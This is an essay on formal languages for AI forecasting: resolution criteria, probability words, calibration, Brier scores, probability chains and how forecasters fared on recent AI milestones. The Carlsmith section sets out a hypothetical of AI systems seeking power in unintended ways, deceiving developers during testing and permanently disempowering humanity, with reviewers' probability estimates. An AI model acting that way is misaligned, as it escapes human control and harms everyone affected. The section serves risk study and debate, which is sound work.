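# Formal languages for uncertainty and argument in forecasting transformative AI

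## What does it take to state a forecast about transformative AI precisely?

Transformative AI means artificial intelligence that changes society or the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution. Researchers, AI companies and forecasting groups publish predictions of when it will arrive and what will follow. Most of these predictions are prose, or a single number supported by prose. Some forecasters want more structure and have borrowed or built formal languages, including chains of conditional probabilities, diagrams of variables joined by arrows (Bayesian networks), estimation programs, and maps of the arguments for and against.

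An ordinary forecast such as "Transformative AI is likely within ten years, given how fast AI is improving" is vague in its claim, its uncertainty and its support. People put the threshold for transformative AI in different places. "Likely" could mean 55% or 90%. A reader also cannot tell which trend the speaker has in mind, or how far it would have to slow before the speaker gave up the conclusion.

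Forecasters work at three levels of formality. The least formal is to use words such as "likely". The next is to give a single number, reached by holistic judgement, which means weighing everything at once without a written model. The most formal is to write down a model or an argument from which the number follows. A number makes the uncertainty precise but doesn't clarify the claim or its support. A written model or argument shows the support. Neither makes a vague claim precise, which can be a serious problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by a small research group, cites a 2023 survey of AI academics. Their median date was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Occupations consist of tasks, so one would expect the two dates to be close.

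### Three claims

A small forecast makes the formal languages easier to compare. It has three parts:

- A: a leading AI company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030.
- B: within two years of that, AI also sets the company's research directions as well as its best researchers do.
- K: computing power for AI keeps growing at its recent rate until 2030.

All numbers attached to these claims are invented for illustration.

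A is based on a milestone that the AI Futures Project calls the Automated Coder, when AI can do all of a leading AI company's coding work. B is based on the group's next milestone, an AI that matches the top human researcher in "research taste", which means skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The word "that" in B refers to the moment of full automation, so B could still come true if automation arrived in 2031 and A failed. K matters because computing power is a main input to AI progress, and its growth could slow as companies reach limits on chips, investment or energy.

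### What would count as A coming true?

On a loose reading, A was true by January 2026. That month Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding product Claude Code, had not written any code himself for more than two months. Cherny said "pretty much 100%" of the code across the rest of the company was AI-generated. But writing code is only part of the work, because somebody still has to decide what to build and under what conditions, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said when he predicted this development.

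In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later he called this "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that it held "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates the share under different definitions. Company-wide, it puts AI's share at about 50% of the code that staff merge into a shared code base, and closer to 90% when all other useful code is included, even scripts that someone runs once. A minority of teams reached 90% on the stricter definition. These estimates are rough because they rest partly on private conversations, but the gap between the two company-wide figures comes mostly from the definition.

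Careful forecasters run into the same problem. Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scores ten predictions made that January. One was that AI had about a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. By August, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples. Readers objected that the agents could not explain the results well enough to write the papers. The author, who had been thinking mainly of the mathematics, judged the wording ambiguous but the prediction "beaten in spirit".

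*Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting platform Metaculus, recommends the Clairvoyance Test, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock popularised among forecasters. A question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event had happened. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because there is no agreed way to tell one kind of AI goal from another.

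Unlike a count of lines, the Automated Coder milestone measures what the AI is worth to a company. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes it as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. But a clairvoyant sees only what a company does, and companies rarely face this choice. Someone would have to infer the preference from, say, a staff survey or an estimate of how much AI speeds up the work.

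Before anyone could score A, then, its author would have to settle at least the following:

- Which company is "leading": the one with the most revenue, the most computing power or the strongest model.
- Whether "coding" covers only merged code, and whether it includes reviewing code and deciding what to build.
- How much computing power the AI may use. The AI Futures Model allows the Automated Coder 5% of the company's supply; an AI that could replace the engineers only by taking all of it would not qualify.
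- Whether the clock stops when the capability exists inside the company or when outsiders learn of it.
- What evidence counts, who judges it, and what happens if the company publishes nothing.
- Whether the forecast allows for governments slowing AI down.

The last item is easy to overlook. In its second-quarter update for 2026, the AI Futures Project conceded that it had been unclear about this. Its supplementary material implied an allowance for non-technical delays, while some of the forecasters explicitly assumed none. The group has since made its forecasts conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. A, as worded here, concerns what actually happens, including any delays.

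Tight criteria can exclude cases the forecast was meant to cover. If A required the company to dismiss its engineers, keeping them on for legal reasons would make A false, even if AI could do all their work. Metaculus suggests covering a broad theme with several specific questions, which spreads this risk but doesn't remove it.

### Words for odds

Intelligence analysts struggled with the language of uncertainty long before AI forecasters did. In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalled in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was far higher than the official had assumed. When Kent asked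 the other board members, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording but not on the probability, and Kent wondered how many earlier estimates had the same flaw.

Kent wanted a vocabulary that would convey a writer's judgement to the reader accurately. He and a colleague, Max Foster, began with 11 phrases and assigned odds to each, but the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They started again from the numbers and settled on five grades between impossibility and certainty.

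| Phrase | Probability | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points either way |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 |
| Probably not | 30% | about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 |

Kent's table has no row for "possible." He reserved the word, without adjectives, for things that were neither certain nor impossible and to which an analyst could not attach odds. The table also leaves small gaps between its probability bands, so it has no phrase for a 15% chance of an AI catastrophe.

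The scale did not become standard. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" thought it gave language a false precision, synonyms kept multiplying, and no drafter would tell the director of the CIA that a handwritten revision broke the rules. Kent also noticed that such phrases do not combine. "We believe" and "likely" each stood for about 75%, so "we believe it likely" should strictly mean 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%, which hardly any writer intends.

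Later studies found more agreement than Kent's anecdote suggests. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a synthesis by Mosteller and Youtz of 20 studies covering 52 expressions. People broadly agreed on what most of them meant, though notably not "possible". In the figures pooled in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), "likely" averages 66% and "very likely" 85%. But meaning also depends on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher chance when the event was common and, among equally common events, when the consequences were worse. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean a higher probability when it describes an "AI catastrophe" than when it describes a "product delay".

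### Credences and scores

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 60% confident in a claim has a credence of 0.6 in it, and should have a credence of 0.4 in its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses a pair of bets to illustrate why the two should sum to 1. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and treats those as fair prices for bets. They will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. They then spend $105 and collect $100, losing $5 whether or not the claim is true.

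A conditional probability is the probability of one claim on the supposition that another is true. The notation P(B | A) stands for the probability of B given A, and the usual definition is

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A).

If A has probability 0.6, and A and B together have probability 0.3, then P(B | A) is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. This definition doesn't involve causes, so P(A | K) might exceed P(A) because computing power helps to automate coding, or because eager investors fund both.

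Credences can be consistent with each other and still be badly wrong, so forecasters also check them against events. A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they state match how often the events happen. For example, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% probability come true. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain. When forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more, rain followed only half the time. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. A forecaster who states the long-run frequency of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but won't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella that day.

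Brier's score rewards forecasters both for calibration and for telling one occasion from another. In the form now common for yes-or-no questions, it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over questions. Lower is better. Brier's original version summed the gaps for both answers, so it comes out twice as large. Take a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 in A:

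- If A comes true, the score is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16.
- If A fails, the score is (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36.
- The score the forecaster should expect is 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24.

The same forecaster would expect a worse (higher) score from reporting any probability other than 0.6. Announcing certainty, for example, would give an expected score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system with zeros and ones is "fooling nobody but himself".

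A will come true or fail only once, which makes a forecast of it hard to check. If the real chance of each of many claims were 70%, a forecaster who said 70% would have a Brier score only 0.01 better, on average, than one who said 60%. It would take more than 300 independent questions to distinguish that lead from luck.

Weather forecasters with no special insight can fall back on past frequency. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three occasions out of ten. Stating 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42 on his original scale, while the actual forecasts scored 0.19. A past frequency used as a starting point is called a base rate, and the set of past cases it comes from is called a reference class. Choosing a reference class for A is difficult because a forecaster could use occupations that machines took over completely, or earlier predictions by AI executives, and get very different base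 rates. An AI catastrophe has no obvious reference class.

### Models and formal languages

Two forecasters may both assign A a probability of 0.6, one because they expect steady growth in computing power and the other because they expect a breakthrough in algorithms. News of a chip shortage should change the first forecaster's estimate much more than the second's, but readers can't tell that from the probability alone. Some official scales have forecasters report confidence separately from likelihood, so readers can see how strong the grounds for a forecast are, but not what they are.

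A written model does lay them out. Suppose a forecaster gives K a probability of 0.6, and gives A 0.7 if K is true and 0.45 if it is false. The laws of probability then fix the answer:

P(A) = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.60.

The result is the same 0.6, but a critic can now dispute one part of the calculation. Someone who gives K a probability of only 0.2 and accepts the other numbers must accept 0.50 for A. K is a crux, a sub-question whose answer would change a person's view on the main question. It is a fairly mild one here, because settling it would only move the probability of A from 0.6 to 0.7 or 0.45.

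In logic, a formal language has a fixed alphabet and a grammar that determines which strings of symbols count as formulas (*Classical Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000). A semantics gives the formulas their truth conditions, and a deductive system determines which of them follow from others. Forecasting languages are often looser, so here a language counts as formal if it has fixed symbols with fixed meanings and rules for deriving one statement from others. English lacks these fixed meanings. Without brackets, "K and A or B" could mean "(K and A) or B" or "K and (A or B)", which can have different probabilities.

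The rules guarantee only that the conclusion follows from the premises. The sum above is correct arithmetic even if 0.7 was a wild guess, and the letter A is only as clear as the English sentence it abbreviates.

Working models are much larger than this one. The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters, and the group says that only some are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a research note from METR, which measures AI capabilities, presents an alternative with eight. It was built partly because the larger model is sensitive to a single parameter, which governs whether the length of task that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing that parameter could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. An outsider could find this weak point because the modellers had written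 the assumption down.

Even so, two of the forecasters used holistic judgement to adjust the model's output for their final forecasts. In December 2025 Eli Lifland moved the median date from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown errors in the model and for data shortages that it left out. Daniel Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides.

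## How well does informal judgement forecast AI?

When Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted their model's output, they trusted their own judgement more than the model. If experienced forecasters will do that anyway, they may not need the model. People who forecast without models have a good record on many subjects, but a much weaker one on AI.

### The case for doing without a model

The best evidence comes from forecasting tournaments, where people assign probabilities to questions about elections, wars or prices and soon learn the answers. In a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, Tetlock and his colleagues called the most accurate 2% of entrants "superforecasters". The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters could tell what would happen from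 what wouldn't 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Their usual method is to start from a base rate and adjust it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how he estimated the share of US ride-hailing trips that driverless cars would provide. He first checked the definitions and whether the institute had calculated the base rate the same way it would calculate the answer. The base rate was 0.27% at the end of 2024. After looking at how other technologies had spread, he assumed that the share would double every year, which gave 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030. He then imagined that the forecast had failed and considered possible reasons, such as a regulatory backlash after a serious accident or Tesla converting a large fleet all at once. Apart from the simple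 arithmetic of doubling, the forecast depends on Mayland's judgement about which comparisons to trust and how much regulators will matter.

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions like these. In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. An AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, on 5 September. On 1 December Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

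*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the ForecastBench result. The human forecasts date from 2024, and the superforecasters made them largely alone, although teams do better. Some AI systems may also be copying market prices, since one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. These objections are fair, but the one about old forecasts doesn't apply to Metaculus, where professionals and bots answered the same questions in the same season.

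The success of AI forecasters is weak evidence for holistic judgement, however, because the best of them don't weigh everything at once. The system that led ForecastBench in July generates sub-questions, searches for evidence on them and combines the forecasts of several models. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, includes a survey of people who build such bots. Among prize winners, 40% of the top 15 said they calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. A forecaster who works with one of the AI companies writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that hard-to-quantify judgement now seems less important than it once did. People often use such judgement in place of analysis that would take too long.

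Kokotajlo's own *What 2026 Looks Like*, posted in August 2021, is a better example of intuition at work. He wrote a history of 2022, then continued one year at a time to 2026, taking the earlier years as given. By his own account the story held up well, and he foresaw larger and costlier language models, a craze for chatbots, and systems that chain many model calls together. He was too slow on at least one point, expecting AI to match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, when Meta announced a system at roughly that level in November 2022. Nobody can give the story a Brier score, because most of its claims have no probability attached and readers have to decide which sentences count as predictions.

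### The record on AI questions

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions, out of 172, that have since been resolved. On four measures of AI progress, both groups had given low probabilities to the results that AI systems later achieved.

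| Result that AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These forecasters expected far more from green hydrogen and from machines that capture carbon dioxide than either delivered, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Over all the settled questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. So far, a good short-range record is little help in deciding whose estimate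 of an AI catastrophe to trust.

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) now surveys more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters about AI. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their estimates of AI's impact between summer 2025 and spring 2026. The increases may have been too small. In the spring survey, panellists forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Less than three weeks after the survey opened, METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

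LEAP asked its panellists when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, defining AGI as an affordable system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work. Assuming that this agreement comes before 2100, the median dates were 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Both groups gave that assumption an 80% probability. Without it, the experts' even-odds date is later, between 2050 and 2065, because an overall probability of 50% corresponds to a conditional probability of 62.5% (0.5/0.8), and the experts' conditional probabilities were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

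The most striking miss was in mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven "Millennium Problems", and by the start of 2026 mathematicians had solved one. Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten reported that summer that top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving another before the year ended. On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). A 5% forecast for an event that happens gets a Brier score of about 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible.

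Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium Problem would be solved by the end of the year. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* collects several forecasts for this particular problem, which were further off. Metaculus's forecast was around 2035 just before the announcement, and the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" five weeks earlier. Claude had put the chance at 0.05% for a 40-day window.

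Mayland's account of an earlier LEAP question on the Millennium Problems helps to explain how careful people arrive at such low numbers. He noted that the seven problems had been around for about 100 years on average and that one had been solved. That is one solution in roughly 700 problem-years, which implies a little under a 1% chance each year of solving one of the remaining six. A forecaster who started from that rate and ended at 5% had made a large adjustment for AI.

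Mayland gave 40% by 2030, when the panel's medians were about 20%, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said his company might be a year and a half from a solution. He gave only 2% for 2027, because LEAP would count a problem as solved only after the Clay Institute recognised the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication. That forecast will almost certainly prove right, even though AI helped to solve two of the problems in 2026.

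Some groups did reasonably well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best AI scored 40.7%. They overestimated progress on a test of software repairs (forecasting 88% against an actual 80.9%) and underestimated it on a cybersecurity test (62% against 82%). Their worst error was expecting three leading AI companies to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

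### One large error or an unsuitable method?

Forecasting researchers disagree about what the misses mean, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some see nothing unusual, because if a forecaster gives many events a 5% chance, some of them should happen. They add that AI capabilities rise together, so a single underestimate of progress since 2022 could explain all the misses. Others suspect that starting from a base rate and adjusting slightly, which works better in other fields, does worse on AI than reasoning from a big idea such as scaling laws (the regular improvement of models as developers add computing power and data).

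If the tournament's four AI results in the table had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But all four depended on how fast language models improved. If they had been perfectly correlated, the chance would be 2.3%, the probability of the least likely result. For the experts, the same calculations give about 1 in 500 and 8.6%. A single mistaken belief about the pace of progress could therefore explain a combination of results that would be very unlikely if they were independent. These calculations treat each group's typical answers as if one person had given them.

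The misses continued after forecasters had updated, which is harder to explain. Forecasters who have corrected an error should afterwards be too high about as often as too low. LEAP's panellists had revised their views upward by spring 2026, and AI nearly reached their year-end forecast within weeks. The 5% and 10% forecasts on the Millennium Problems came later still. In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup, and a bot then won it. Such a list overstates the problem, because people collect striking misses and forget the forecasts that were about right. Even so, the evidence seems to suggest that the usual method suits AI poorly.

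A likely reason is that a base rate is evidence only about the process that produced it. More than 160 years of failure to prove the Riemann hypothesis was strong evidence about human mathematicians but very weak evidence about thousands of AI agents. Forecasters have done better when they could extend a recent trend in AI itself. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, the Forecasting Research Institute fitted a line to past scores and projected that LLMs would match superforecasters in November 2026. It announced that they had done so four months before that date. Epoch AI attributes the cybersecurity miss partly to respondents who didn't extend the existing trend. But extending a trend can also fail. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold in 2025, in line with past growth, and it grew nearly fivefold.

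### Two wordings and two dates

Forecasts can also contradict each other before any event tests them. In the best-known case, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines able to do every task and 2116 for machines able to do every occupation.

Occupations consist of tasks, so anyone who thinks there is a 50% chance that every task could be automated by 2047 must think there is at least a 50% chance that every occupation could be automated by then. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would do.

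The researchers assigned the two questions at random to different people, so no single respondent need have been inconsistent. But random groups of that size should hold similar beliefs, so the questions must have produced most of the gap. One possible cause is that people who got the occupations question considered particular jobs before answering it, including one they thought would be among the last to be automated, which may have brought the hardest cases to mind.

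The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled belief and formed one in response to the wording. Quoting 2047 alone as "what AI researchers expect" is therefore misleading. The survey can still detect a change in mood when the wording stays the same. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the tasks date moved from 2060 to 2047, and the occupations date moved from 2164 to 2116.

### Should forecasters invent numbers at all?

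A contradiction like this is easy to spot because both answers are numbers, but the numbers don't show which answer to change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, accepted both points in *When (Not) To Use Probabilities* (2008), an essay that mainly warns against made-up probabilities. His example was an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A speaker had given at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the papers showing it to be safe were mistaken, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that, if they were, the machine would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives a chance of at least one in a million, which could be mistaken for a research finding.

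Yudkowsky objected to putting figures on the worry that the papers might be wrong and nobody knew what would follow, because the figures made it seem more authoritative. He did not object to the worry when it was stated in words. Calling a vague feeling "one in a thousand" doesn't make such things happen once in a thousand times, and he thought people often do better to use the feeling directly. He would have preferred to debate whether to ban physics experiments whenever the proof of their safety is less than certain, because debating a general rule leads people to think of past cases.

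In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, focused more on how people combine their guesses. A sequence thinker breaks a decision into questions, makes a best guess at each, and accepts whatever the guesses together imply. A cluster thinker considers the decision from several separate perspectives and weighs the conclusions they lead to. One wild guess can dominate a sequence thinker's result, for instance when somebody multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous benefit. Cluster thinking reduces this risk by giving a shaky perspective only limited weight, however extreme its conclusion.

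Karnofsky favoured cluster thinking for reaching decisions and sequence thinking for developing and discussing ideas, since a sequence lets other people see which step they reject. Lifland divided the two in much the same way when working with the AI Futures Model. Karnofsky also liked that cluster thinking pulls conclusions back towards the normal. This is a sensible protection against clever arguments for strange conclusions, but it would often have made forecasts about AI since 2022 less accurate.

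Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving numerical probabilities for events that can't be repeated. His opponents accept a 40% probability of drawing a white ball from an urn with 400 white balls and 600 black ones, because anyone can repeat the draw and count. They see no comparable basis for a 45% chance that people will land on Mars by 2050. Alexander replies that anyone who calls a landing "fairly likely" is already making an estimate in less convenient terms. He also argues that a probability doesn't have to show how much the speaker knows. The right probability of heads is 50% both for a coin known to be fair and for one heavily biased in an unknown direction, and the speaker can describe the difference in knowledge separately.

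Alexander also notes that practised forecasters are well calibrated on one-off events. The tournaments support this for elections and wars. The claim is much weaker for AI, because events that good forecasters gave a 10% chance or less have kept happening. Critics can show this only because the forecasters gave numbers. A forecast of "unlikely" would also have been wrong about the Millennium Problems, but nobody could have measured the size of the error.

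Alexander and Yudkowsky disagree less than their titles suggest. Alexander defends stating a credence, while Yudkowsky mainly objects to feeding invented credences into a calculation and believing the result. A forecaster could accept both views and give AI a 5% chance of solving a famous problem without multiplying that 5% by four other guesses.

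## What happens when an argument about AI risk is written as a chain of probabilities?

In several well-known estimates of AI risk, a forecaster lists the steps that would lead to some outcome, guesses the probability of each, and multiplies them. Supporters like the method because critics can say exactly which step they reject. Opponents think it can make almost anything look unlikely, including events that later happen.

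Rearranging the definition of conditional probability gives P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). Doing the same for more claims gives the chain rule:

P(A₁ and A₂ and ... and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × ... × P(Aₙ | A₁ and ... and Aₙ₋₁).

Every factor after the first is the probability of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened, which can be very different from the probability of that step on its own. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and each is equally likely. The chance of six heads in a row is 1/2, because if the first toss lands heads, the other five must as well. A forecaster who gave every toss a probability of 1/2 and multiplied them would get 1/64.

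The product is also only the probability that every listed step happens. Take the three invented claims again: computing power keeps growing (K), a leading company's coding is fully automated by the end of 2030 (A), and AI sets the company's research directions within two years of that (B). If K has probability 0.6, A has 0.7 given K, and B has 0.5 given both, the product is 0.21. But A and B could both be true even if K were false. If A has probability 0.45 in that case, and B again has 0.5 given A, this adds 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.09. The probability of A and B together is therefore 0.30, and the chain through K leaves out almost a third of it.

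### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), written at the funder Open Philanthropy, estimates the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The estimate covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people.

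| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
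| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. On premise 3, he worried that developers select systems for how they behave in training, without directly controlling or understanding their objectives. But a dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy, and he expected testing to expose many that weren't actively deceiving their developers. On premise 5, he pointed out that $1 trillion is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less severe than humanity losing control of the world.

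He asked readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. His central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% with his mood, and the product ranged from about 0.1% with low probabilities for the premises to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had come to think more likely.

Anyone can rerun the calculation with newer information. Someone who thinks the AI systems of late 2026 already satisfy premise 1 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the product to 7.9%. Also raising premise 2 from 80% to 100% gives 9.9%. Faster progress than Carlsmith expected therefore no more than doubles his estimate, unless it also changes the probabilities for the premises about alignment, damage and disempowerment.

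Reviewers disagreed most about those later premises. Open Philanthropy invited reviews from researchers and philosophers, and in 2023 Good Judgment collected forecasts from 21 superforecasters. The table shows a few of the answers, including those of Lifland, Kokotajlo, and the philosophers Christian Tarsney and David Thorstad.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
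| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Superforecasters (medians) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Kokotajlo's overall estimate is about three million times Thorstad's, yet they almost agree on when the technology will arrive (77% and 75%). They disagree mainly about whether safe systems will be much harder to build than unsafe ones and whether a costly failure would grow into a complete loss of control. If they had published only their overall estimates, readers could easily have assumed they disagreed about the pace of AI.

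Two of the overall probabilities differ from the product of the probabilities in their rows. Kokotajlo's six numbers multiply to 44%, but he gave 65% overall and said he was worried about the multi-stage method itself. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of their median overall forecast. This gap doesn't necessarily mean anyone made a mistake, because the median of individual forecasters' products generally differs from the product of their medians.

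### Ten steps to transformative AGI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied the same method to timelines in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. The contest defined AGI as AI that can quickly and affordably learn nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to mean systems already at work on a large scale, doing most human jobs for under $25 an hour.

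| Step (by 2043) | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AI equivalent to one human costs less than $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, capable robots and build them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
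| Delays caused by AI itself do not | 90% |
| Wars do not | 70% |
| Pandemics do not | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any framework with ten factors is almost bound to give a low answer, and they consider two errors that could make theirs unfair. They argue that it doesn't overlook parallel paths, because its steps are generic enough to cover many kinds of AI, and that it doesn't use unconditional probabilities by mistake, because they adjusted the later numbers to assume that the earlier steps succeed. They expect companies to build chip factories much faster in a world that has invented AGI than today. But they also expect governments in that world to regulate more and to be more likely to go to war, so the adjustment makes some later steps less likely. Their odds for dates after 2043 are much higher, so the same steps don't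 always lead to a tiny number.

Their defence leaves out timing. If cheap, capable AI arrived in 2030, manufacturers would have 13 years to expand before the 2043 deadline, and a war would have to cause a very long delay to make them miss it. If it arrived in 2042, almost any disruption would be enough. A yes-or-no step doesn't distinguish these cases, but early success on the first steps should raise the probabilities of the others.

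By late 2026 the first step looks much more likely than 60%, now that AI has helped to settle two Millennium Problems. The second is harder to judge. AI systems learn mathematics and programming quickly, partly because computers can check the answers, but much human work can't be checked this way. Advances in mathematics are also weak evidence about robots. Even if a reader assigns 100% to both steps and leaves the other eight unchanged, the product is only 1.7%.

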